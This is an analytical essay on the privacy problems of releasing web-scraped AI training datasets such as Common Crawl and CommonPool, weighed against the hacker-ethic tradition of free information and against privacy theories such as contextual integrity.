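# Personal data in released AI training datasets: free information against privacy

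## How personal data gets into a released training dataset

A training dataset is the collection of text, images or other records from which an AI model learns. The largest ones hold billions of items, which their builders collect mostly by web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. Some builders keep their datasets private, while others release them to people outside their own group, often to anyone who wants to download them. Releasing a dataset lets researchers and small companies that could never scrape the web themselves work with material on the same scale as a large firm, and it lets outsiders check what the dataset contains.

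When a scraper copies websites, it also copies the personal information on them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in scraped image datasets, cites an earlier audit that documented personal information in the well-known training datasets C4, LAION-2B-en and The Pile. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes in detail how such information gets into a dataset. Its authors, Hong, Hutson and colleagues, are computer scientists and lawyers who audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. They trace personal information through five forms: a website, a web archive, a table of web addresses, a downloaded dataset and a trained model. They estimate that CommonPool includes at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people with a public presence online.

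### From website to model

Suppose that in 2016 a graphic designer looking for work puts her résumé on her personal site. She posts it as an image with a line of alternative text, the description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind visitors. The résumé includes her name, photograph, phone number and home address, and the names and phone numbers of two former managers as references.

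Hong and colleagues distinguish four roles. The data subject is the person the information is about. The data owner usually made the image and holds the copyright, the data uploader put it online, and the site host maintains the website and sets its terms. The designer fills all four roles for most of her page. The two managers are data subjects who uploaded nothing and may not know that the page exists. The roles are split among more parties when the image is on someone else's platform, which is more common. Of the 168 résumés that the auditors matched to people with an online presence, 134 came from three domains that serve images for Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare.

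A site host who wants to keep scrapers out can publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but scrapers can ignore it. Large publishers still use the file often. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press report, the top 1,000 websites block Common Crawl's bot more widely than any other. The designer has no reason to think about any of this in 2016, since most hosts who now restrict scraping for AI began to do so only in 2023 or later.

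Much of AI development relies on Common Crawl, a free web archive. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit behind it in 2007 to give crawl data to researchers who couldn't gather their own. Its crawler moves from page to page, obeys robots.txt and stores what each server sends back. The nonprofit publishes a new archive about once a month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers usually filter the raw archive before training on it. Filtered Common Crawl data made up more than 80% of the text units used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

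Common Crawl's *Frequently asked questions* describe its data as a sample of the web that normally includes only part of any given site, so Hong and colleagues overstate when they call a web archive a snapshot of the entire internet. The crawl's main engineer told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that its share of all existing addresses is "very, very small". The crawler prioritizes pages near the core of the web's link structure, so it is probably less likely to capture an obscure personal site than a busy hosting platform. If it does reach the designer's site, it stores the page's code, including the web address of the résumé image and the alternative text. If the résumé were typed into the page as ordinary text, the crawler would store all of it. Common Crawl describes its archive files as immutable once written, so later edits to the page do not change the older crawl.

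An archive of this kind is too disorderly to train on until a curator processes it. Gadre and colleagues, the curators of CommonPool, took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted every image address with its alternative text. They removed duplicates and then downloaded 16.8 billion images from the live web. Automatic filters removed sexual and otherwise toxic material, and face-detection software marked the position of each face it found. After the curators also removed images that appear in the tests used to score models, 12.8 billion image-text pairs remained.

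The curators published a table of links to the images, not the images themselves. Each row gives an image's web address, the accompanying text and metadata such as the image's size and digital fingerprint. One of the table's 12.8 billion rows links to the designer's résumé. This stage also involves a dataset annotator, who adds information such as the face positions, and a dataset distributor, who hosts the release for others. For CommonPool, the curators were also the annotators, and the distributor is Hugging Face, a company whose website is a standard place to share datasets and models.

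To get the images, a user runs a script that the curators supply. The script downloads whatever it finds at each address in the table, so each user scrapes the web again and gets the designer's complete résumé. By default the script blurs the faces that the software detected, but users can turn this off, and blurring a face doesn't hide the name and home address printed beside it. The script also saves the metadata that cameras embed in photographs, which sometimes includes the owner's name and the exact location. When Hong and colleagues wrote their paper, Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its sister datasets. The curators say they intend the data for academic research and do not condone its use in deployed products, but the licence they attached to the table permits commercial use.

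Some of those users are model developers. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does better at a task such as matching images to captions. The weights don't store the training records as files, but models retain some records closely enough to reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation, and Hong and colleagues cite work that extracted more than a thousand training images from image generators. The model user is whoever types requests into the finished model. The model subject is a person about whom the model helps to decide something. Our designer could become one by applying for a job at a company that uses the model to screen applicants' papers.

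The curator has the most leverage of all these actors, because information from millions of sites passes through one dataset to thousands of developers and their users. Hong and colleagues therefore argue for acting on the dataset instead of on each model in turn.

Personal data also enters training datasets from sources other than the open web. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines collections of scanned business documents that became public through lawsuits against tobacco companies. The documents contain Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees, job applicants and people who wrote to the companies. None of these people was a party to the lawsuits. Developers have since downloaded and mirrored the collections widely as training data, and nobody can now ask those people for their consent.

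### The forms a release can take

Common Crawl releases full files. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announces that month's crawl of 2.14 billion pages and includes lists of every file in it. Adding a standard prefix to each line of these lists produces a working download address. A full-file release exposes everything in the dataset to anyone, in bulk and as the crawler found it. Recipients don't need the original websites, which may no longer exist.

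CommonPool instead publishes a list of image addresses. If the designer deletes the résumé from her site in 2024, anyone who downloads CommonPool afterward gets an error message in place of the image. In April 2025, a little over a fifth of the addresses that Hong and colleagues tried no longer worked. Deleting the image gives her some control over future copies, but users who downloaded it before she deleted it still have it, and she has no control over the row in the table, which keeps the address and alternative text. The table also includes the coordinates of her face, which were not on her website. Users can blur her face with them or, just as easily, extract it.

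Under access on request, the publisher gives the files only to applicants who identify themselves and state a purpose, usually under a signed agreement. Recipients see the same personal information as in a full-file release, but there are fewer of them, and the publisher has a record of who they are. This protection depends on recipients keeping to the agreement, because a leak would make the files public.

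A developer can also publish the model weights but keep the training data private. Strangers then cannot browse the designer's résumé, though they may be able to extract whatever the model memorised. However, neither she nor an auditor can search the dataset for her name. Companies that develop models often do not disclose what they trained on, which leaves her no direct way to find out whether her résumé was included.

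### What the GDPR covers

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the use of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the data subject. Even without a name, an identification number, a location or a combination of traits is enough if it allows someone to single the person out. The designer's résumé is personal data, and so is the alternative text if it names her.

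The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which it defines to include collection, storage, use and "dissemination or otherwise making available". Releasing a dataset that contains personal data is therefore processing, even if nobody trains a model on it. The person or body that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and is legally responsible for that processing. There can be several controllers between the original website and the trained model. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board of Europe's data-protection authorities (EDPB) issued for consultation in July 2026, treats a scraper and a developer who later reuses the scraped data as each responsible, in principle, for their own processing. The draft does not cover organisations that scrape only to supply others and do not intend to train models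 themselves, a description that seems to fit Common Crawl, but this omission does not exempt them from the GDPR.

The GDPR might not apply to dataset curators outside the EU. It binds controllers established in the EU, and controllers elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Hong and colleagues think large-scale scraping could count as monitoring, which would make the GDPR apply to some American curators.

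A controller needs at least one of six legal grounds for processing personal data:

- the data subject's consent;
- necessity for a contract with that person;
- a legal obligation;
- the protection of someone's vital interests;
- a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- a legitimate interest, meaning a lawful interest for which the processing is necessary and which the person's own interests and rights do not override.

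Private companies that scrape data for AI training mostly rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis, because they have no contract with the people in the data and usually can't reach them to ask for consent.

The European Parliament and Council prohibited the processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. This data covers health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation and a few similar matters, so a résumé that mentions a disability or a union post falls under the rule. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". The second may cover what the designer disclosed about herself, but not what other people posted about her.

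Two general principles matter most for training data. Purpose limitation means that a controller must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes, with some latitude for scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest. Data minimisation means that the controller may process only the data the purpose requires. The designer published her résumé to find work, and a model can learn from it what a résumé looks like without her home address.

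The consumer privacy laws of California and Oregon exclude "publicly available" information, within limits. The GDPR has no such exemption, so a photograph on an open blog is personal data just as one in a company's private files is. The EDPB adds that people who put their data on a page open to everyone have not thereby consented to scraping.

An open release is useful because anyone can use it for any purpose, including ones its curators never thought of. Common Crawl applies "as few restrictions as possible" to its archive because it believes in open data. But how data protection law applies depends on who takes personal data and for what purpose, and the curators of an open release cannot know who will download it or why.

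## The case for free information

The case for open release draws on ideas about computers that are decades older than the web. In the late 1950s, a dozen or so young programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent their nights at the console of an early computer, the TX-0. They called themselves hackers, and the word did not yet suggest breaking into anything. Levy (1984), in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, drew six principles from the way they worked and called them the hacker ethic:

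- Nobody should limit access to computers, or to anything else that can teach a person how the world works.
- All information should be free.
- People should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
- Hackers should judge each other by their hacking and ignore degrees, age, race and position.
- A person can create art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can change people's lives for the better.

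The formulation is Levy's. The hackers wrote no manifesto and, in his account, agreed on all of this without much discussion.

They reasoned, on practical grounds, that nobody can repair or improve a system without knowing how it works. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the hackers wrote their own tools, punched them on paper tape and kept the tapes in a drawer by the console. Anyone could take the best version of a program and improve it, which saved everyone else from writing it again. Levy gives the example of a routine that converts binary numbers into decimal ones. A clumsy programmer might need a hundred instructions. The hackers got it down to about fifty and were stuck there until one of them, Jenson, got it down to 46 by working out the digits in reverse order while still printing them correctly. He posted his version on a bulletin board, and the others understood the method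 once they could read the code.

The hackers generalised from programs to everything else. A computer stops working if one of its parts cannot get information from another, and they thought any system would benefit from the same easy flow. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a person described in a file often has a stake in who reads it.

### What "free" can mean

The tradition's best-known slogan comes from Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Brand conceived the first Hacker Conference, which brought together 150 programmers in November 1984, as Levy recounts in the 2010 edition of *Hackers*. In one session, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak urged companies to let engineers leave with ideas that the companies did not want to develop. According to Techdirt's *Error 402*, Brand's slogan was a reply to Wozniak.

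Long Now's *Info free story* gives the remark in Brand's own later wording. It begins, "On the one hand information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable." Brand explained that "the right information in the right place just changes your life." The half that people remember is that information also "wants to be free", which Brand put down to the falling cost of distributing it. The remark ends, "So you have these two fighting against each other." On the recording, Brand was more tentative, saying that information only "sorta" wanted to be expensive and "almost" wanted to be free.

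Brand's full remark is an observation about prices, not a demand. He returned to it in his 1987 book *The Media Lab*, in a passage that Ogle (2009) discusses in *Free Information, Not-Free Information, and the Tension Between Them*. The dispute there is about price, copyright and intellectual property, and privacy does not come up.

When Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, says that information should be free, he means that anyone should be allowed to copy and adapt it. A program can cost money and still be free in this sense. Other people may mean that information should have no price. A dataset that its publisher gives only to approved researchers, at no charge but with restrictions, is free only in this second sense. CommonPool is free in both senses, because the table of links costs nothing and its licence allows even commercial use.

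Brand's "wants" also refers to the tendency of information to spread once copying is easy. This tendency is real, and it explains how copies of the graphic designer's résumé can reach thousands of hard drives, but it does not justify their spread. If anything, it is a reason to take care before a release, because mistakes are just as easy to copy.

### Code, scholarship and government records

Free software turned the hackers' habit into a programme against owners' legal control over code. In *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems*, the computer scientist Denning (1990) asked Stallman what he meant by free information, and Stallman answered that "all generally useful information should be free". He excluded confidential information about individuals and credit card data, which he did not count as generally useful. He argued that passing on generally useful information makes humanity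 as a whole richer, whoever gives it and whoever receives it.

Not all hackers went this far. The first definition of *hacker ethic* in the Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of hacker slang, is the belief that sharing information is a powerful good and that hackers have a duty to share their expertise, above all by writing open-source code. According to the entry, most hackers accept this, but only a few believe that all information should be free and that any proprietary control of it is bad. The entry ascribes that view to GNU, Stallman's free software project, though Stallman's own answer to Denning was narrower.

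The open access movement applied the idea to scholarship. Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, wrote its most militant text, the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, in 2008. He complained that a handful of companies had locked up the world's scientific and cultural heritage, much of it research that publishers sell back to the universities whose staff wrote it. He called on people with library access to download journal articles and share them with everyone else. His opponents were publishers, but the manifesto also urges readers to buy secret databases and post them on the web, and makes no exception for databases about people.

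In December 2007, a group of open data advocates, including Swartz, met in California and drew up eight principles for open government data. The first calls on governments to release all public data, which it defines as data not subject to valid privacy, security or privilege limits. It does not specify which privacy limits are valid. Of all these texts, these principles deal with privacy most directly, probably because governments hold so many files on private individuals.

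### Owners, institutions and private persons

None of these movements targeted personal data. A defender of the tradition could go further and claim that it only ever targeted owners and institutions, not private persons, and most of the evidence supports this. Denning notes that "information" meant software and technical knowledge about systems where the MIT hackers formed their principles. When they broke rules, they did so at the institute's expense. Levy describes a "Midnight Requisitioning Committee" that took electronic parts from storerooms at night, and comments that its otherwise honest members did not seem to think of this as stealing.

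Even hackers who broke into other people's computers thought personal files should stay private. Denning talked with nine of them, aged 17 to 28, and also interviewed the editor of a hacker magazine who used the name Frank Drake. They told her that information about security technology should be open but that the confidential records it protects should not. They thought it wrong to break into hospital systems or to read confidential information about individuals. Drake worried about the large data banks that companies were building. He suggested that each person might co-own the information collected about them and control its use, which is close to what data protection law tries to achieve. Under the Jargon File's second definition of the hacker ethic, breaking into a system for fun is acceptable only if the intruder commits no theft, vandalism or breach of confidentiality. Germany's Chaos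 Computer Club later added the protection of private data to its own version of the ethic.

The word "never" is still too strong. Denning acknowledges that some hackers broke into the credit database of TRW, a company that kept files on American consumers. Emmanuel Goldstein, who spoke for hackers in the press, replied that the invasion of privacy had happened earlier, when companies collected the files and let thousands of people consult them legally. His criticism of TRW is fair, but it does little to excuse the break-in. Denning also did not claim that her study was scientific. She spoke with a few people who had good reason to present themselves as harmless.

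A larger difficulty for training data is that nearly all of these hackers' privacy exceptions concern confidential information, such as a hospital file or a credit record behind a password. The designer's résumé was on an open website, so most of the exceptions would not cover it. Drake's version would, because he wanted companies to publish information "that is not about individuals". Stallman's test is harder to apply because one stranger's phone number is not generally useful, but a dataset of billions of web images, some of them résumés with phone numbers, is useful to anyone who trains a model.

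Institutional records also contain information about private people. Litigation made the tobacco companies' files public, as hackers might have wanted, but those files included job applicants' Social Security numbers. Hackers opposed the owners of information, but their principles do not protect private people who appear in the owners' records.

### What outsiders can do with the data

Like the TX-0 hackers, people who study AI models need to see inside a system to understand it, and the argument for releasing training data begins with this need. To replicate an experiment on a model, researchers train it again, usually with one change, such as a filter removed or a source left out. Without the data, they can question the finished model but can't directly find out which records shaped an answer. CommonPool's curators built it for such experiments. Teams select different subsets of one pool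 and train on them with the same code, so differences between the resulting models come from the choice of data.

CommonPool limits this benefit because it is released as links, which stop working over time, so two teams that download it in different years do not get the same images. This makes the experiment harder to repeat, but it also gives the designer some control over future copies. Releasing the full files would solve the researchers' problem but take that control away from her.

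Access to the data also lets outsiders check a developer's test scores. If the training data included the test questions, the model may have memorised the answers, which would make its score a poor measure of its ability. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with its tests.

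Auditors need access to a dataset to look for harm in it. Hong and colleagues could count résumés in CommonPool only because its curators had published it. A private dataset scraped from the same websites presumably includes many of the same documents, but no outsider can check. Open datasets therefore attract most of the public criticism, and a developer can avoid it by publishing nothing. This perversely rewards secrecy, and is perhaps the best privacy argument for openness. But audits require only that some outsiders have access. An auditor could do the same work under a signed agreement, as long as the company could not choose someone friendly to it.

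### How little developers disclose

The companies in the transparency index include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Wan and colleagues gave each company one point for each of 100 items of information it makes public. Two team members scored every item independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

Companies did worst on the 34 "upstream" items, which cover what goes into a model. Twenty of these concern data: where it came from, how the company processed it, how large it is, and whether any third party has direct access to it. The rest cover computing power, training methods and cost. The average company earned 9.2 of the 34 points and the median company 6. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned three or fewer each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34, so full disclosure is possible for a commercial developer.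 However, IBM mainly serves business customers and does not compete with ChatGPT for users.

The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of declining transparency than it appears, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made many of the others stricter. Stronger evidence is that only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Disclosure about data was already poor in 2024, when companies averaged 34% on the questions about training data, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The 2025 scores cover models that were current in May of that year, and newer models may differ.

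A company can publish a model's weights without fully describing its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies that release their weights score higher on average than those that don't, but that three of the most prominent, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are in the bottom half of the ranking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had good reason to report a better result.

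Lawmakers have begun to require developers to publish information about their training data, as California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act do. A published description can show that a model was trained on web scrapes and licensed news, but it doesn't let people search the data for their names or let researchers train on it.

### Competition and small languages

Advocates also defend open datasets as a way to offset the advantage of companies with private ones, but web data offsets only part of it. Developers also use data that a newcomer cannot get by scraping the web. Wan and colleagues list conversations with the developers' own users, material licensed from publishers, new text and ratings by paid workers, and synthetic data generated by other models.

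Strong competition among models evidently does not depend on leading developers opening their datasets. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model with downloadable weights was three points behind the best closed model on a widely used ability index, at 60% of the price. Seven of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight models from China. These developers caught up, or nearly caught up, without releasing the recipe for their training data. The argument for open datasets is better suited to universities, nonprofits and small companies, which can't afford to collect data on that scale. Public money can help them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the training code and the data.

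Speakers of small languages depend on data that someone else gathers and shares, because commercial developers have little reason to collect text or speech in a language with few paying customers. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. The example supports access to data more than free release, because the broadcaster chose a licence under which the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. The speakers wanted the technology without having to release their recordings to everyone.

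### Doctorow's defence of scraping

In *Podcasting "How To Think About Scraping"* (Doctorow, 2023), the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow defends copying from the web, even when a website's owner forbids it. One of his examples is the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has saved copies of web pages since 1996. It usually obeys sites that ask its crawler to stay away, but in 2017 it stopped doing so for news sites, because some of them rewrite published articles without telling readers, and only an outside copy can prove it. Another is the Austrian programmer Mario Zechner, who used supermarket prices he had recorded over time to show that the chains were colluding. He collected the prices through data connections that the chains provided and could shut off. If they did, he would have to scrape their websites, and Doctorow thinks the law should protect that scraping,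 precisely because it would hurt the chains' profits.

These examples involve the traditional targets, institutions with something to hide. Two others involve private individuals. Linguists scrape casual online conversation because it gives them, for the first time, a huge written record of informal speech. They cannot ask millions of mostly anonymous speakers for permission. Doctorow guesses that the speakers "probably wouldn't object". His better point is that university ethics boards review such studies and that linguists publish findings about groups without exposing individuals. This safeguard protects people when researchers publish results, but it would not protect them if the raw conversations were released.

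The other example is a human-rights project in Colombia, in which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and a partner organisation merged more than 100 databases of killings, child-soldier recruitment and other crimes from the country's civil war. Doctorow says a language model estimated which records described the same killing and which armed group had committed it. The result helped show that right-wing militias were responsible for most of the crimes. He uses the case to argue that neither language models nor the scraping behind them is harmful in itself. The case also shows that data about private people can serve their interests, since nobody could have established the pattern without records of individual victims.

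Doctorow makes an exception for privacy. He condemns Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to build a face-recognition system that it sells to police forces, companies and authoritarian governments. He thinks copyright law is the wrong tool against it, because a photographer could take a thousand pictures of someone and sell them to Clearview without anyone infringing copyright, and the person in them would be no better off. He wants a US federal privacy law that lets individuals sue, and he expects it to put Clearview out of business without restricting useful scraping. He argues that the law can permit scraping for one purpose and forbid it for another, although companies like Clearview tell the public to accept the bad uses along with the good.

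That answer works better for scraping than for open release. Someone who scrapes data has a particular purpose, and a law can judge them by it. The curator of an open dataset, by definition, lets people use it for any purpose, so a company like Clearview may download the same files as a linguist. Someone who accepts all of Doctorow's reasoning can therefore still object to publishing a dataset containing faces and home addresses.

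### Who gains most from open data

Critics object that free data helps the best-funded users most. Anyone can download a web archive, but few can afford the computers to train a leading model on it. OpenAI, which built GPT-3 largely on Common Crawl's free archive, now discloses almost nothing about its training data. On this view, free archives are a public subsidy to a few large companies, and the people whose résumés and photographs they contain lose some of their privacy.

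Defenders of openness can reply that withholding data would hurt the weak more. A large company can run its own crawler, buy licences and learn from its own users. Losing CommonPool would barely affect Google, but it might force a university laboratory to give up a line of research. Stallman's argument also supports openness here, since a gain for a rich recipient does not cancel the gain for a poor one. Doctorow adds that requiring permission tends to favour whoever has bargaining power. He reports that video game voice actors already have to begin their recording sessions by signing over the right to train a model on their voices. However, his example concerns copyright, and lawmakers could write a privacy right that people cannot sign away.

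The reply is convincing about competition, because the large developers' advantage lies in computing power and private data, and closing public datasets would leave both intact. But it only compares users of the data, and so leaves out the designer, whose home address is in it. Each additional download puts that address on another computer, where a stalker could find it without a large developer's computing power.

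## The case for privacy, among hackers and in privacy theory

Some hackers came to share the worry about addresses like the designer's. The Chaos Computer Club, West Germany's best-known hacker group, grew out of a 1981 meeting of computer enthusiasts and began with much the same hopes as American hackers. In the first issue of its magazine, in 1984, the club demanded a free and uncontrollable worldwide exchange of information among all people, as quoted in Röhr's history of its early years, *Ursprünge und Entwicklung des Chaos Computer Clubs in den 1980er Jahren* (2013). By the end of the decade, the club had added two rules to Levy's six principles. They read "Don't litter other people's data" and "Make public data available, protect private data" in the club's *Hacker Ethics*.

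### How the club came to its two rules

The rule against making a mess of other people's data seems to have appeared in print first, in a 1988 essay by Reinhard Schrutzki, a club member, in Wieckmann's *Das Chaos Computer Buch*. Schrutzki considered it self-evident. He had no rule about private data yet, but he called personal data the Achilles heel of unrestricted information for everyone, because people could not live together in trust if anyone could look up anything at any time.

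The second rule was a slogan at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in Hamburg in December 1988. A report in the club's magazine, *Die Datenschleuder* (1988), presents the slogan alongside a campaign to let environmental groups see official files, and announces a plan to distribute encryption programs to everyone. Röhr credits the rule to Wau Holland, one of the club's founders.

Accounts of the reason differ slightly. The club cites the intense discussions that followed after a few West German hackers offered their skills to the KGB, the Soviet secret service. *Avantgarde der Computernutzung* (Erdogan, 2021), a history of German hackers, traces both rules to that affair and to the "NASA hack", in which young hackers broke into a network of the American space agency, got scared and turned to the club for help in 1987. The dates fit the NASA hack better, because the KGB affair became public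 in March 1989, two months after the congress, although some members may have heard of it earlier.

The club was concerned about personal data before either scandal. In February 1987 its magazine reported a computer scientist's finding that the state could identify people in the supposedly anonymous national census. In April it discussed a planned federal register of people with HIV, which would leave out their names. According to the article, the government did not dispute that someone could re-identify them and answered only that the law forbade it. The author doubted that the domestic intelligence service would obey the law.

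That same month West Germany introduced a machine-readable identity card, and the club responded by demanding a "machine-readable government" that citizens could inspect. At the congress in December 1987, Schrutzki called for opening all computer systems that stored no personal data. Another member, Steffen Wernéry, gave the example of radiation and pollution readings that people could look up from home. Their proposals matched the second rule in substance, a year before the slogan appeared. The scandals probably made the club want a written code, but the distinction between public and private data came from its dispute with the state over files on citizens.

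The new rules did not stop hackers from reading files. Erdogan points out that the rules never specified which databases were off limits. Erdogan also quotes a 22-year-old hacker who told sociologists around 1990 that all databases were open, even those of nuclear research institutes, as long as he changed nothing and harmed nobody. The club later moved further toward privacy. Its spokeswoman Constanze Kurz told the broadcaster DW that the KGB hack had been "an absolute transgression", and by then the club's volunteers were campaigning for data protection.

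### The cypherpunks

In the United States, the magazine editor Frank Drake asked Denning in 1989 whether securing large databases of information about people really served those people. Such security keeps intruders out but does not protect the people in the database from its owner. The cypherpunks, a group of programmers who began meeting near San Francisco in 1992, wanted to keep personal data out of these databases.

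Eric Hughes, one of the founders, set out their position in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). He distinguished privacy from secrecy, since people share private matters with some others but secrets with nobody, and defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Someone who buys a magazine with cash exercises this power, because the shop does not need to know who the customer is. Hughes wanted each party to an electronic transaction to learn only what the transaction requires. This resembles the data minimisation that the GDPR later required, but Hughes did not trust governments to provide it. He expected people to get it from encryption and anonymous payment systems, which the cypherpunks would write themselves.

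Hughes accepted that information wants to be free and even wrote that it "longs" to be. He argued that companies and governments would always talk about people because they gain by it, and he opposed laws to silence them because he valued free speech above privacy. His manifesto therefore gives the designer little help, because encryption protects what a person has not yet revealed, and she had already put her résumé on an open website.

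Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks and once a subscriber to the cypherpunks' mailing list, popularised the maxim of privacy for the weak and transparency for the powerful. It appears in *Cypherpunks* (2012), which he wrote with Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club and two others. The maxim is similar to the club's slogan demanding a machine-readable government, but it adds a reason. Citizens can learn from a minister's appointments what the government is doing in their name, while officials who see a welfare claimant's appointments mainly gain more control over the claimant.

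However, the powerful and the weak often appear in the same document, as in the tobacco companies' files. Most people in a web scrape are also hard to classify as either. The designer's former managers, for example, had power over her at work, but that doesn't justify giving their phone numbers to strangers.

### Responsibility for turning people into data

Rockwell and Berendt (2017), in *Information Wants to Be Free, Or Does It?*, reject the idea that information wants anything. They think their colleagues in the digital humanities, where scholars build digital archives, use the slogan to avoid responsibility for their own choices. Their term "datafication" covers decisions about what to capture, how to label it and who may have access. On this account, CommonPool's curators made one such choice when they marked the position of every face and another when they attached a licence that allows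 commercial use.

Rockwell and Berendt also examine the rights people invoke for open archives. Freedom of information developed mainly so that citizens could hold governments to account. Freedom of expression belongs to the speaker, so anyone who cites it to justify digitising other people's words assumes that those people wanted a wide audience, and many did not. Privacy limits both freedoms because it "ties information back to the person" whose autonomy may suffer when the information circulates.

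The essay draws on a mistake that Rockwell's team nearly made. The team was testing a tool for collecting tweets when Gamergate, a bitter online conflict over video-game culture, broke out. It began saving tweets with that hashtag and added material from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. The researchers didn't realise they needed to think about ethics until they started depositing the data in a repository. They then published a statement of their position there and shared selected subsets. They also asked what right they had, as critics of the Gamergate community, to decide how an archive would represent it.

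Some of Rockwell and Berendt's examples go beyond individual privacy. In many Aboriginal communities, a story belongs to the community, and people tell it to the right person at the right moment. Publishing it in an open archive makes it available to everyone at once, and one storyteller's consent may not be enough to permit that. They also cite the writer Édouard Glissant, who claimed that peoples have a "right to opacity", meaning that they need not make themselves fully understandable to others.

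They ask for a continuing relationship of care between archivists and the people in their archives, and acknowledge that they offer no procedure. Archivists who hold survivors' testimony can attempt such a relationship, but the curators of CommonPool, with its 12.8 billion images, cannot. A critic could take that as a reason not to release such a dataset, and its curators could just as easily reply that the standard was made for small archives.

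### Where the club's rule gives no answer

The club's rule about public and private data works for the cases its members had in mind. Under it, the state should publish its budget and radiation readings, and a hospital should keep its patients' files private.

The rule is unclear about private people who appear in places that anyone can visit, because "public" can describe either data that anyone can reach or data about public affairs. The German wording, "öffentliche Daten nützen", calls for the use of public data, so under the first meaning it would encourage training a model on the designer's résumé. The club explains that the rule should strengthen the freedom of information that concerns the public, which favours the second meaning. That meaning excludes a freelance designer's home address, wherever she posts it.

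Even the second meaning does not settle the following cases:

- **A forum post.** A patient describes her illness on a forum that anyone can read. The subject is as private as a hospital file, but she published it herself because she wanted answers from strangers.
- **A court judgment that names a witness.** Courts exercise state power, so citizens need to see how they reach decisions. The witness may only have happened to be standing at a bus stop. German courts usually remove names from judgments before publishing them, while American courts usually leave them in, and both could claim to follow the club's rule.
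- **A photograph of a crowd.** A demonstration is a public event, and each face in the picture belongs to someone who may not want an employer to know about it. If the photographer chooses a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse the picture, that settles only the copyright.

In a 2005 editorial in *Die Datenschleuder*, the Chaos Computer Club described its congress's relationship with photographers and camera crews as very tense from the start, and justifiably so. Evidently, attendees did not think that going to an event with hundreds of other people meant agreeing to appear in pictures of it.

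### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that people share information in particular settings, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, and that each setting has norms about who may tell what to whom. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting. She calls this contextual integrity. The theory does not depend on sorting data into public and private.

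Nissenbaum checks a flow of information by describing five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions under which the information passes. Suppose the designer has epilepsy and in 2016 asked on an open patients' forum whether a new drug would affect her driving. A crawler later copied the page, and a curator released it in a training dataset.

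| Element | On the forum | In the released dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The designer | The curator |
| Recipient | Other patients and anyone looking for advice on epilepsy | Anyone who downloads the dataset |
| Subject | The designer | The designer |
| Type of information | Her illness, her medication and her driving | The same |
| Conditions of transfer | She offers it in return for help, and readers use it to help her or themselves | Recipients may use it for any purpose the licence allows |

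When a forum post is copied into a released training dataset, the sender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing change, even though the words and the person they describe do not. In Nissenbaum's theory, breaking the established norms for any one of these elements is a prima facie violation, even if the forum never required a password.

The verdict is provisional, because otherwise the theory would forbid every new use of information. In a second stage, Nissenbaum compares the new flow with the old one. She asks who gains and who loses, how the new flow affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Patients use the forum to help each other, and they may stop describing their symptoms if they expect strangers to collect the posts. But a model trained on thousands of such posts might answer the next patient's question well. The developer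 could probably achieve this benefit without including patients' nicknames.

The theory also applies to a photograph of a crowd. In a newspaper, the photograph shows readers that many people marched. Once a company runs face recognition on it, the type of information changes, because the company now learns that a particular person was there.

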